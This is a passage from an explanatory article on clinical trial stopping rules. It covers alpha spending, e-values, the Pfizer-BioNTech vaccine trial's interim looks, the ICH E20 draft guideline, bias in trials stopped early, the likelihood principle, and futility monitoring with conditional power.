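In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets devised a way to set stopping thresholds without knowing when later looks will take place. The planners choose a spending function, α(t), which gives how much of the trial's permitted false positive rate may be used by the time a fraction t of the information is in. It rises from zero at the start to the full rate at the end. At each look, the statistician calculates how much α(t) has risen since the previous look, then sets the threshold z-score so that the chance of crossing it now, without having crossed an earlier one, equals that increase. This calculation uses only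 the looks that have already taken place.

The function that imitates O'Brien-Fleming comes from the running total B. Imagine someone watching B continuously for a useless treatment and stopping if it ever reaches a level c. For every path that has touched c by time t and finished above it, there is an equally likely mirror image that touched c and finished below. The chance of having touched c is therefore twice the chance of being above it at time t, or 2 × [1 − Φ(c/√t)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to 0.025 at the end of the trial (the half of the 5% that covers false benefits) gives c = 2.24. The spending function is then:

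α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)]

The Pocock-type function, which *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) also uses, is α(t) = 0.025 × ln(1 + 1.718t). By the halfway point, it has released 62% of the 0.025 error budget, compared with 6% for the O'Brien-Fleming type.

Suppose a trial will end after 400 deaths, with one interim look planned at 200. The O'Brien-Fleming function allots 0.15 of the 2.5 percentage points to that look, which gives a threshold of 2.96. If the trial continues, the final threshold is 1.97. The next table shows what happens if the board meets earlier or later than planned.

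| Deaths at the look | Share of information | Error spent (percentage points) | Threshold at the look | Final threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 40% | 0.04 | 3.36 | 1.96 |
| 200 | 50% | 0.15 | 2.96 | 1.97 |
| 240 | 60% | 0.38 | 2.67 | 1.98 |

Suppose the board meets after 160 deaths and the z-score is 3.1. That would have been enough to stop the trial at 200 deaths, but it isn't enough at 160, so the board lets the trial continue. It may then add an unplanned look at 280 deaths. The function gives a threshold of about 2.45 for the extra look and raises the final threshold only slightly, from 1.96 to about 2.00.

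This flexibility is limited because the calculation assumes that the results do not influence the timing of the looks. If a board calls an extra meeting because the treatment is just short of the boundary, it breaks that assumption, and the true error rate may be higher than the stated one. The planners also have to choose the function before the first look. Otherwise someone could compare several functions with the data and pick one whose boundary the treatment has already crossed.

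### Tests that are valid at any stopping time

A spending function still needs a planned end, because t is a fraction of the planned total. Some newer methods don't need one, and let people check the data after every patient and continue for as long as they like without raising the false positive rate above its limit.

One of these methods uses e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the treatment does nothing. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) explains it as a bet. A gambler starts with one dollar. Patients enter the trial in pairs, one on the new treatment and one on the control, and for each pair the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the money on the treated patient doing better. The money is multiplied by 1 + λ if only the treated patient recovers and by 1 − λ if only the control patient does. It stays the same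 if both recover or neither does.

The gambler's money is the e-value. If the treatment is useless, the game is fair and the gambler has one dollar on average, no matter when the game stops. If the chance of ever reaching $40 were higher than 1 in 40, a gambler who quit on reaching $40 would have more than one dollar on average, which is impossible in a fair game. So a rule that declares a benefit at $40 has a false positive rate of at most 2.5%, however often anyone looks at the data. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939. The threshold never changes, and the guarantee holds even with only a few patients, when the normal curve may be a poor approximation.

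A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval misses the true effect 5% of the time, so someone who calculates a new one every month has a higher chance that at least one will miss it. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals, and the chance that any of them ever misses the true effect is at most 5%.

The e-value has lower power than an O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated 50,000 trials with up to 200 patients in each group, in which 45% of treated patients and 30% of control patients responded. With 20 looks, the O'Brien-Fleming type of boundary detected the benefit 86% of the time and the e-value did so 72% of the time. With five looks, the figures were 87% and 69%. Uncorrected testing at each of 20 looks gave 14.8% false positives, against a target of 2.5%.

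The two valid methods, the e-value and the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, both stopped after about 140 patients per group on average, so the e-value did not reduce the number of patients needed either. In 14% of the simulated trials only the O'Brien-Fleming boundary detected the benefit, and in 0.2% only the e-value did. The e-value detected it less often partly because its false positive rate was 1.2%, less than half the rate allowed.

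The gap was about two percentage points for the largest effects they tried and 28 for some of the smallest. They also simulated a trial with 2,000 patients per group and the death rates from RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments in which dexamethasone cut deaths from 25.7% to 22.9%. The e-value had 31% power, whereas a single ordinary test at the end would have had about 54%.

The choice of λ also strongly affects the chance of detecting a real benefit. In the main simulation the best value was 0.31, and a cautious stake of 0.10 would have found the benefit only 12% of the time. A bad choice can waste the trial, though it doesn't produce extra false positives.

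A confidence sequence loses much of its power because it must remain valid at arbitrarily large sample sizes, a guarantee that most trials cannot use. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) point out that a drug company can often enrol only a few thousand patients. They propose intervals that are valid at every moment between a chosen start and end. These are narrower than a confidence sequence, and two versions are continuous forms of the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries.

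Calculations with the running total suggest that checking the data continuously reduces a trial's power only slightly, so long as the trial has a maximum size. With the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, continuous checking requires a final z-score of 2.24 instead of 2.04. A trial that would have 90% power without any interim looks keeps about 88%.

Tests with no fixed end are more useful when nobody can say how long a trial will run. Sokolova and Sokolov mention REMAP-CAP, a permanent trial of pneumonia treatments that began to prepare for Covid-19 patients within days of the pandemic declaration and eventually randomised more than 24,000 people. The pandemic determined the timing of its analyses. Sokolova and Sokolov still recommend the older boundaries for a standard trial with planned looks, perhaps with an e-value as a second record of the evidence.

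### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial

The 2020 trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine had detailed stopping rules, and the companies changed the schedule shortly before the first look. BioNTech sponsored the trial and Pfizer ran it, according to the protocol, Pfizer's *A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study*. Half the participants received the vaccine and half received a placebo. Information accumulated as participants fell ill, so the companies scheduled the looks by the number of Covid-19 cases. They planned interim looks at 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases and a final analysis at 164.

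The rule was Bayesian, meaning it used the probability that the vaccine worked, given the data and a starting assumption. At each interim look, success required a probability above 99.5% that the vaccine prevented more than 30% of cases. At the final analysis, 98.6% was enough. The planners chose these thresholds to keep the ordinary false positive rate below 2.5%. Like the Haybittle-Peto boundary, the rule set one strict standard for every interim look and an easier one at the end.

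In practice the board only had to count the cases in each group. The vaccine would succeed if the vaccinated group had no more than 6 of the first 32 cases, 15 of 62, 25 of 92, 35 of 120 or 53 of 164. These limits correspond to an efficacy of about 77% at the first look and 52% at the last.

Some outside experts accepted that the statistics behind the first look were valid, but objected that 32 cases were too few for a vaccine that billions of people might receive. Their concern was reasonable. If exactly 6 of the 32 cases had been in the vaccine group, the trial would have met its criterion even though the true efficacy could have been anywhere from about 43% to 92%. A boundary limits the chance that a useless vaccine looks effective, but it doesn't make the estimate precise or help detect rare side effects.

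After discussions with the FDA, the companies dropped the 32-case analysis and agreed to wait for at least 62 cases. The count had reached 94 by the time of the first analysis. On 9 November 2020 they announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective, so no more than 8 of the 94 cases were in the vaccine group. The limit at 92 cases was 25 in that group. A split of 8 to 86 is about 6.4 standard errors better than 30% efficacy, while an O'Brien-Fleming spending function would have required about 2.7 at that point, so the vaccine would have passed any of the boundaries.

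Dropping a look, even this late, removes one chance of a false positive, so it can only lower the overall false-positive rate, provided that the people who drop it have not seen how the groups compare. Adding an early look or lowering a threshold would have been much harder to defend.

The companies continued the trial and kept counting cases after it passed the boundary. At the final analysis, 8 of the 170 cases were in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 95%. Pipeline Review reported that after about six months of follow-up there were 77 cases in the vaccine group and 850 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 91.3%. The *Summary of Clinical Efficacy* (2021) in the companies' licence application has separate sections for the interim, final and updated analyses, so regulators could check whether the interim result had held up.

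### The ICH E20 draft guideline

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings regulators and drug companies together to agree on common standards. In June 2025 it approved a draft guideline, E20, on trials whose design can change while they run, including trials that can stop early. The FDA published the same text that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025).

Under the draft, sponsors should settle the number and timing of the interim analyses, the stopping rules and the statistical methods before the trial begins. The boundaries have to control the false positive rate. Sponsors also have to explain why they need an adaptive design and correct their estimates for the exaggeration that early stopping can cause. An independent board should review the unblinded results, and the sponsor should not see them. The draft allows some deviation in timing, for example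 to fit board meetings, and Lan and DeMets's method accommodates such changes.

Under the E20 draft, a low p-value alone is not enough to stop a trial early for benefit. A trial that stops early has fewer patients and less follow-up, so it provides less information about side effects, secondary outcomes and particular groups of patients. The draft therefore calls for a minimum amount of data before any look that could stop a trial for benefit, and gives preventive vaccines as an example. Critics of the 32-case analysis made a similar argument in 2020.

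More results usually arrive between the cut-off for an interim analysis and the closing of the database. Under E20, sponsors should report both the interim result and the result from all the data, and investigate any important difference between them. AstraZeneca's first announcement in March 2021 would not have met this standard, because it gave only the interim figure.

The E20 draft distinguishes between rules that a board must follow and rules that it may override. Some statistical methods are valid only if everyone follows the rule exactly, and the protocol must say so when it uses one. E20 favours methods that leave room for judgement where possible, because an unexpected safety problem could make the planned decision a bad one. It recommends non-binding rules for futility for the same reason. A board can continue a trial that has crossed the boundary for benefit without raising the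 false positive rate, but declaring success below the boundary would push that rate above the promised level.

E20 does not recommend particular statistical methods, so sponsors and regulators must choose between Pocock, O'Brien-Fleming and other boundaries. E-values could also be acceptable because they control the false positive rate, although Sokolova and Sokolov warn that few regulatory reviewers know them well.

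Drug companies have broadly welcomed the draft E20 guideline but dislike having to justify adaptive designs. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports their complaint that a conventional trial seems to need less explanation. The complaint is reasonable for simple designs. A long justification for a well-planned interim look with an independent board would serve little purpose, because the draft accepts that such a look may add very little uncertainty. A trial that might change its dose, size and patient population along the way needs more justification. The draft warns that adjusting the sample size to the interim results can more than double the false positive rate if the final analysis ignores the change.

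The ICH Assembly, which gives final approval to guidelines, did not finalise E20 at its June 2026 meeting, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*. Its next meeting is scheduled for 17 and 18 November in Prague, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. The FDA labels its version a draft that is "not for implementation", and the British regulator, the MHRA (2025), says its consultation has closed and it is still analysing the responses. Existing regional guidance continues to apply until the ICH agrees on a final text.

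## What a result means after a trial stops early

Doctors need an accurate estimate of a treatment's benefit to weigh it against side effects and cost, and a trial that stops early may not provide one.

### Why the estimate tends to be too high

The trial in the earlier example was planned to end after 400 deaths, with one interim look at 200 and a z-score of 2.96 needed to stop. Suppose the treatment really cuts the death rate by 28%, which gives the trial about 90% power. At 200 deaths, a z-score of 2.96 corresponds to an estimated cut of 34%, so the trial can stop at that look only if chance has pushed the estimate above the true 28%. Across many identical trials, the results would be roughly as follows.

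| | Share of trials | Average estimated cut in the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that stop at 200 deaths | 25% | 40% |
| Trials that continue to 400 deaths | 75% | 25% |
| All trials, counted equally | 100% | 29% |
| All trials, weighted by number of deaths | 100% | 28% |

The trials that stop overestimate the benefit, and the ones that continue slightly underestimate it because chance made their first-half results worse. The overestimate is smaller if the interim analysis comes later. With an analysis at 300 deaths and a threshold of 2.34, about two-thirds of the trials would stop, and their average estimate of the benefit would be 32%.

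Many real trials have stopped with far less data. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) examined 143 trials. In the median trial, only 66 patients had experienced the event that led to stopping. The median risk ratio was 0.53, meaning the treatment appeared to nearly halve the risk. Few treatments work that well, so many of these estimates were probably too high.

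### The Bassler study and its critics

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) measured how much trials that stop early exaggerate treatment effects. It compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 that addressed the same 63 questions and did not. Reviewers who could not see the results decided which trials were similar enough to compare.

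Across the 63 questions, the relative risk in trials that stopped early was on average 0.71 times the relative risk in the other trials on the same question (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically show a reduction of about 43% (0.71 × 0.8 = 0.57). For 39 of the questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no statistically significant benefit when combined.

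The gap was much larger when stopped trials had few events. The ratio was 0.37 for stopped trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for 200 to 500, and 0.88 for more than 500. About three-quarters of the stopped trials had a stopping rule, but having one made no clear difference after adjustment for the number of events. Bassler and colleagues therefore recommended rules that require a large number of events before a trial can stop.

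Statisticians objected in four letters to the same journal, published together as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor argued that the study had sorted trials by their results and then compared those results. They likened this to a drug trial in which someone waits to see which patients do well and then assigns those patients to the drug group.

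Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure across all the results it might produce, so the term does not apply to a subset chosen for its results. By their account, designs that allow early stopping have negligible bias overall. Leaving the stopped trials out of a combined analysis can create bias, since this removes the luckiest results and keeps the unlucky ones.

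The example trial supports much of this criticism. Its design is nearly unbiased overall, yet comparing the trials that stop with the ones that continue gives a ratio of 0.81. Selection alone would therefore produce a ratio below 1, and 0.71 does not measure a fault in the stopping procedure. Pooling all the trials, weighted by deaths, recovers the true 28%, while leaving out the stopped ones gives 25%.

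Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney, of the US National Cancer Institute, defended early stopping with examples. In one example, a trial that added chemotherapy to radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus stopped enrolling after 90 patients whose results could be analysed. After three years, 30% of patients given both treatments were alive, compared with none of those given radiotherapy alone, and trials that did not stop early gave consistent results. Korn and Freidlin had also found that the results of cancer trials seldom changed much between stopping and later follow-up, and their simulations showed little difference when the true effect was large. As Bassler and colleagues point out, these findings don't show what happens when the true effect is small or absent.

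Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied for the original team that comparing the stopped trials with all the trials, including the stopped ones, still gave a ratio of 0.85. For cancer and blood diseases, the ratio in the main comparison was 0.75, so those trials were not an exception. The 0.85 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same comparison in the example trial gives 0.84. But the example does not count against their other argument, which is that a famous early success may discourage researchers from running further trials, and journals may prefer to publish successes. The less lucky results that should balance the average may therefore never appear.

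Several of the critics had a financial interest in flexible trial designs. Scott Berry was president of a company that designs such trials, and Donald Berry owned part of it. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney reported no conflicts. Both sides accept that a single trial stopped early will probably overstate the benefit, especially if it has few events, so a doctor who reads only that trial should expect a smaller effect in practice.

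### Adjusting the estimate

Ellenberg wrote the fourth letter with David DeMets and Thomas Fleming, who helped invent two of the best-known methods for setting boundaries. They accepted that trials tend to stop early at a "random high" in the data, but said that existing methods could correct for it. They would not have objected to a paper that simply urged researchers to use those methods. In the 2005 review, however, 129 of the 143 trials reported no analysis adjusted for early stopping.

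One kind of adjustment finds the true effect for which the design would produce the observed estimate on average. Suppose the example trial stops at 200 deaths with an estimated cut of 40%. The corrected figure is 38% if the average covers every way the trial could have ended, and 28% if it covers only trials that stop at that look.

The second correction addresses the exaggeration more directly, but it can give implausible results. If the trial had only just crossed the boundary, with a z-score of 3.2 and an estimated 36% cut in the death rate, this correction would suggest that the treatment raises the death rate by 11%, while the first would still give a 35% cut. Trial planners therefore need to choose the method in advance, since someone choosing afterwards could pick from widely different answers.

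Under the draft E20 guideline, sponsors should plan before the trial how to adjust for the bias that early stopping introduces. Berry Consultants (2025), Scott Berry's company, objected that removing bias can make an estimate less precise, and that sponsors should first use simulations to check whether the bias is large enough to matter. This objection is sensible for a late interim look, where the exaggeration may be only a few percentage points, but weaker for a trial that might stop after only 66 events.

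Readers also need to know how a trial came to stop. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, recommends that reports give the reason for stopping, say who made the decision and describe any part the funder played. It warns that unplanned looks at the data after very few events are especially likely to find a result that is extreme by chance.

A different approach combines the result with a prior, which is a probability distribution describing how plausible each effect size was before the trial. Suppose a sceptic's prior has the same weight as 100 earlier deaths that showed no difference between the groups. Combining it with the example trial reduces the estimate from 40% to between 28% and 29%. The sceptic would make the same correction if the trial had been planned to end at 200 deaths. On this view, the result needs adjusting because large effects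 are rare, whether or not the trial stopped early.

### The likelihood principle

Dennis Lindley and Lawrence Phillips discussed a simple version of this disagreement in 1976. Someone tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails. The one-sided p-value, the probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least this favourable to heads, depends on when the person meant to stop.

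If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, the p-value is the chance of nine or more heads:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.073

If the plan was to stop at the third tail, it is the chance of at least nine heads before that tail. This happens when the first 11 tosses contain no more than two tails:

(1 + 11 + 55) / 2,048 ≈ 0.033

With a threshold of 0.05, the same 12 tosses are significant under one plan and not under the other.

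The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of p, the coin's chance of landing heads. It is 220 × p⁹(1 − p)³ under the first plan and 55 × p⁹(1 − p)³ under the second, where fewer sequences are possible because the last toss has to be a tail. The factors 220 and 55 do not depend on p, so they cancel when two values of p are compared. Under either plan, the result is 4.8 times as probable if p is 0.75 as if the coin is fair.

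According to the likelihood principle, two results provide the same evidence about p if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor like this one. The p-value violates the principle because it also depends on results that did not occur, such as ten heads, and the plan determines which of those results were possible.

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the principle from two premises that many of its opponents accept:

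- **Sufficiency.** Within one experiment, a detail carries no evidence about p if its probability, given the rest of the data, is the same for every value of p. For example, once the number of heads in 12 tosses is known, their order does not matter.
- **Conditionality.** If someone chooses between two experiments at random, in a way that has nothing to do with p, the evidence comes only from the experiment that took place. A laboratory that draws lots between a precise scale and a crude one, and gets the precise one, can ignore the errors the crude one might have made.

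If we draw lots between the two coin-tossing plans and carry out the one drawn, we can treat the whole procedure as one experiment. If the result is nine heads and three tails, the 12-toss plan is four times as likely as the third-tail plan to have produced it (220 to 55), whatever the value of p. Learning which plan was used therefore gives no further information about p, so by sufficiency the result is equally good evidence under both. By conditionality, the result from either plan is the same evidence about p as it would have been if that plan had been the only one. The two results must therefore be equally good evidence even when nobody draws lots.

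The philosopher Deborah Mayo argued in a 2014 paper that the two premises cannot both apply in the way Birnbaum's derivation needs. In her view, treating the two results as equivalent within the combined experiment means averaging over both plans, which is not allowed under the conditionality principle. Other writers have defended the proof or offered new ones, and there is still no agreement. Birnbaum himself later gave up the likelihood principle because it did not control the probability of error.

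### The Bayesian case and the reply from error control

Bayesians don't need Birnbaum's proof. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1, which cancels the 220 or the 55. Someone who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely will conclude there is a 4.6% chance that the coin does not favour heads, whichever plan produced the data.

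Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, defended this view at a meeting in London in 1959, recalling that he had once thought it scandalous to claim that the stopping rule was irrelevant and now could hardly believe that anyone resisted the idea. James Berger and Robert Wolpert gave the fullest defence in their 1984 book *The Likelihood Principle*. Part of the view's appeal is that a stopping rule may exist only in a researcher's head. Two researchers might toss the coin together, one planning to stop after 12 tosses and the other at the third tail. It would be odd if the same tosses gave them different evidence about the coin.

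Peter Armitage, at the same meeting, agreed that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. A researcher can keep adding patients until the z-score passes 1.96 in either direction and the result counts as "significant". With a useless treatment, the chance of this happening is about 37% after 100 equally spaced looks and 53% after 1,000. With no limit on the number of patients it is 100%, though the number needed could be impractically large. The running total of the results usually varies by about the square root of the number of patients, but it occasionally swings further, and by the law of the iterated logarithm these swings eventually exceed any fixed multiple of the square root.

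Mayo has built a general account of evidence on this kind of objection, in which data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Sampling until the result is significant is a test that a useless treatment cannot fail, so passing it is very weak evidence that the treatment works. The stopping rule matters on her account because it changes how likely a false claim is to fail the test.

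The Bayesian answer depends on the prior. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the treatment having no effect at all and spreads the rest over a range of possible effects. If the z-score reaches 1.96 only after 10,000 observations, the estimated effect is tiny, and with a typical range the result favours no effect by about 15 to 1. The argument about the gambler's money in the previous section also applies here. If the treatment is useless, the chance that the data will ever favour a benefit by 20 to 1 is at most 5%, no matter how long the researcher continues.

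A flat prior, which treats all effects as equally likely and gives no special weight to zero, offers no such protection. With this prior, a one-sided p-value of 0.025 corresponds to a 97.5% probability of benefit. Armitage's researcher will therefore become 97.5% sure of an effect in one direction or the other, even if there is none. Armitage's objection still matters because many trials use something close to a flat prior, which seems neutral.

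The Bayesian position is hard to fault for someone who has a well-considered prior and wants to know what one set of data shows. But a regulator judges many products from companies that can choose when to stop their trials, and it needs to know how often its procedure will approve a useless product.

### How regulators treat Bayesian designs

On 12 January 2026 the FDA announced a draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Under this guidance, a trial usually succeeds if the probability that the treatment effect exceeds some minimum, *a*, is greater than a threshold, *c*. There are three ways to set *a* and *c*.

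A sponsor can choose the required probability c so that the ordinary false positive rate stays at 2.5%, as Pfizer and BioNTech did in their trial. With a flat prior and five looks, requiring a 97.5% probability each time would give a false positive rate of about 7%. Raising the requirement to 99.2% at every look, which is Pocock's boundary expressed as a probability, brings the rate back to 2.5%.

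The FDA draft also allows sponsors to limit false positives with a sceptical prior. If the prior is centred on no effect and has as much weight as a quarter of the trial's planned data, the sponsor can keep the 97.5% requirement at all five looks with a false positive rate close to 2.5%. The z-score needed to meet the requirement is 2.94 at the first look, when the prior outweighs the data, and falls to 2.19 by the last look as data accumulate.

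Alternatively, the sponsor and the FDA can interpret the probability directly. If the prior fairly represents what was known beforehand and the trial ends with a 98% probability of benefit, the chance that the treatment doesn't work is 2%. Unlike the usual false positive rate, this is the chance that the treatment doesn't work given a positive result. A third option is to set the threshold by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

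The second option suits trials that borrow information from earlier ones. For example, the main analysis of Rebyota, a gut-bacteria treatment the FDA approved in 2022, combined data from a large trial with data from a smaller one. Borrowing usually raises the ordinary false positive rate, and the FDA no longer treats that rate as a good measure of how much a trial has borrowed. But sponsors have to justify the prior, report what happens with other reasonable priors, and set success criteria for every interim look. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that in the draft the FDA not only permits Bayesian methods but also asks sponsors to show in advance how their designs will perform.

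International regulators are more cautious about Bayesian methods. In a footnote to the Bayesian section of the E20 draft, ICH says its members had not fully agreed on the section and asks the public when such methods would be appropriate. The draft accepts Bayesian rules for interim decisions if the final analysis controls the false positive rate in the usual way. Trials that borrow outside data need a much longer justification, because a poorly chosen prior can produce too many false positives.

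Berry Consultants complained that this section treats Bayesian methods and borrowing as almost the same thing. It said that most Bayesian adaptive trials use weak priors that the data soon outweigh. It also argued that holding a trial to the usual 2.5% false-positive rate after borrowing favourable data would cancel out the benefit of borrowing. The first complaint is fair. The second depends on the borrowed data being relevant, which the regulator often doubts.

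The same company wanted E20 to state more firmly that boards should follow the rules they agreed on. It disliked that the draft repeatedly calls the rules "anticipated", which suggests that a board may treat them as optional. The European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2026) shows that the drug industry association EFPIA submitted several of the same points in almost identical words, so the two submissions should not count as independent opinions.

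The European Medicines Agency has not settled its own position. In its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), the agency asks how to judge error control without conventional statistics and what sponsors should provide to show that Bayesian stopping rules are safe. It plans to publish its final answer in June 2028.

### Pre-specification without the p-value

A written plan is useful even to readers who accept the likelihood principle. Under that principle, the stopping rule is irrelevant only if it depends solely on the data the researchers report. If a sponsor stops a trial because of worrying results and leaves them out of its report, the decision to stop is itself evidence, and readers who ignore it will be misled. A plan that specifies the interim analyses and the data cut-off in advance makes such omissions easier to notice.

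The likelihood principle also applies to the likelihood of all the data, so a sponsor who reports only the most favourable outcome has hidden most of the evidence. Naming the endpoint beforehand guards against this under any theory of statistics. The prior should also be chosen beforehand, because someone who has seen the results can choose one that leads to the conclusion they want.

Planners compare stopping rules before any data exist, so they must consider all the results that might occur. A Bayesian planner will want to know how many patients the trial is likely to need under each rule, and how often it will end with evidence strong enough to change what doctors do. These calculations depend on the stopping rule even if the interpretation of the final data does not.

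The sponsor and the regulator may have different priors and interests. Suppose a regulator with a flat prior approves any drug that reaches a 97.5% probability of benefit, and a company with a useless drug can look at the data ten times and stop when it likes. The drug will pass about 10% of the time, instead of the 2.5% expected with a single look. The regulator can prevent this by agreeing on the looks and thresholds with the company before the trial starts.

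## Stopping for futility

Agreeing with a regulator on interim looks and thresholds limits false claims of success, but it doesn't settle what to do when interim results are disappointing. The new treatment may be doing only as well as the control, or better by much less than its developers hoped. If the trial continues, more people will spend months on a treatment that probably doesn't work, but stopping it may mean that patients never get a treatment that would have helped them.

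### What futility means

*Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a trial can become futile, or unlikely to show a benefit by its planned end. One, which it calls operational futility, is when the trial can no longer answer its question. ACTIV-4B tested drugs against blood clots in Covid-19 outpatients, and its organisers expected 4% to 8% of the control group to die, have a clot or suffer another serious event. After 558 patients had started treatment, only five across all four groups had suffered such an event. The trial stopped because it would have had too few events to show whether the drugs worked.

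In other cases the trial can show that the treatment doesn't work. A trial of the HIV vaccine AIDSVAX in 5,417 people found an efficacy of 6%, with a p-value of 0.59.

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether a null result (one that is not statistically significant) is likely, and whether it would be informative. To answer the second question, statisticians can repeat the original power calculation with the event rates seen so far. If the power is still high, a null result would be informative, and a disappointing trial may be worth continuing. For example, doctors who already use the treatment may give it up only after a full-sized trial has failed to show a benefit.

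Stopping a trial for futility does not prove that the treatment has no effect. Suppose a trial with 90% power reaches its halfway point with a z-score of 0.5. The estimated benefit is 22% of what the planners hoped for, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a harm about two-thirds the size of the hoped-for benefit to a benefit slightly larger than they hoped for. The result doesn't suggest harm either, since the treatment is a little ahead, and boards use separate boundaries to monitor for harm.

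Some boards use a rule based on the size of the treatment's effect instead of the trial's chance of success. Three trials of the blood thinner heparin in critically ill Covid-19 patients shared a Bayesian rule under which they could stop once there was a 95% probability that heparin improved the odds of a better outcome by less than a fifth. The trials met this criterion and stopped.

### Conditional power

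Conditional power is the probability of a significant final result, given the data so far and an assumed treatment effect. Its calculation uses the same running total as the stopping boundaries described earlier, B(t) = √t × Z(t), where t is the information fraction. At the end of the trial t is 1, so the running total equals the final z-score.

Let b be the running total at the interim look and θ the z-score the trial would reach on average if the assumed effect were true. As before, the remaining patients add an amount that does not depend on b and has a variance of 1 − t, but its average is now θ(1 − t) instead of zero. The final z-score therefore has an average of b + θ(1 − t) and a standard deviation of √(1 − t), and the chance that it exceeds 1.96 is:

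conditional power = Φ( [b + θ(1 − t) − 1.96] / √(1 − t) )

In the example, t is 0.5 and z is 0.5, so b is 0.5 × √0.5, or 0.354. There are two common choices for θ:

- **The current trend.** If the remaining patients do as well as the earlier ones, the running total will double to 0.707. That is 1.77 standard deviations below 1.96, so the conditional power is about 4%.
- **The effect assumed at design.** A trial with 90% power has a θ of 3.24. The second half would add 1.62 on average, for an expected final score of 1.97. The conditional power is about 51%.

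*Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) points out that nobody knows the true effect, so neither assumption gives the trial's chance of success, though these figures are easy to misread that way. The design assumption looks optimistic after weak results. The current trend sounds more realistic, but an estimate from half the data is very imprecise.

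Predictive power deals with this by averaging the conditional power over all possible effects, weighted by how plausible each is given the interim data. With a flat prior, the expected final z-score is still 0.707, but its standard deviation rises from 0.707 to 1 because the true effect is uncertain. The chance of a final z-score above 1.96 is then about 10%.

### How the assumption decides the outcome

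Many trials consider stopping if conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far, falls below 20%. A trial with a z-score of 0.5 at the halfway point would stop under this rule if the calculation assumes that the current trend will continue, but would carry on if it assumes the treatment effect the trial was designed to detect.

At a single look, each of these rules stops the trial if the z-score is below a minimum. The table gives that minimum for a 20% threshold in a trial with 90% power, and how often the rule would stop the trial if the treatment had no effect or if it worked as well as planned.

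| Effect assumed for remaining patients | Chance of success if z = 0.5 | Stop if z is below | Useless treatments stopped | Effective treatments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 4% | 0.97 | 83% | 9.2% |
| Average over effects (flat prior) | 10% | 0.79 | 79% | 6.7% |
| Design effect | 51% | −0.36 | 36% | 0.4% |

If the futility calculation assumes that the current trend will continue, a trial of a useless treatment would use 58% of its planned patients on average, compared with 82% if it assumes the effect in the trial's design. However, about one in eleven trials of an effective treatment would also reach the stopping threshold. Some of those trials would have failed anyway, so power falls only from 90% to about 85%.

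Repeated looks make the loss of power much worse. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that with six equally spaced looks, the current-trend rule cuts power from 90% to 69%. Under the design assumption, power stays at or above 87.5% even with continuous checking. They recommend the design assumption for the main calculation and accept that fewer trials of ineffective treatments will stop early.

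Edwards and colleagues found the same trade-off when they recalculated conditional power in finished trials. When they assumed the current trend would continue, conditional power could fall below 10% after only 20% to 30% of a trial if the treatment had no effect, but it also swung widely in trials of treatments that worked.

A current-trend rule stopped enrolment in the lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2, which later produced a significant result. The trial compared the drug nintedanib with a placebo, both added to chemotherapy, and its endpoint was the time until the cancer grew or the patient died. In March 2011, with 346 of the planned 713 events, the conditional power was 10% under the current trend but would have been 62% under the design assumption. The board recommended stopping enrolment. In the final analysis, with 498 events, the rate of growth or death was 17% lower with nintedanib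 (p = 0.04).

Chance may explain part of this reversal, and a p-value of 0.04 is not strong evidence that the drug works. The interim analysis also relied on treating doctors to judge whether the cancer had grown, whereas the final analysis relied on central reviewers.

Reverse conditional power is the chance of interim results at least this poor in a trial that finishes with a z-score of exactly 1.96. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest stopping if it falls below 2.5%, and recommend the method because it needs no assumption about the effect. But the formula gives the same number as predictive power with a flat prior, 10% in the example. The rule protects power mainly because the 2.5% threshold is so strict. At the halfway point, it stops a trial only if the treatment has done no better than the control.

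### Beta spending and the loss of power

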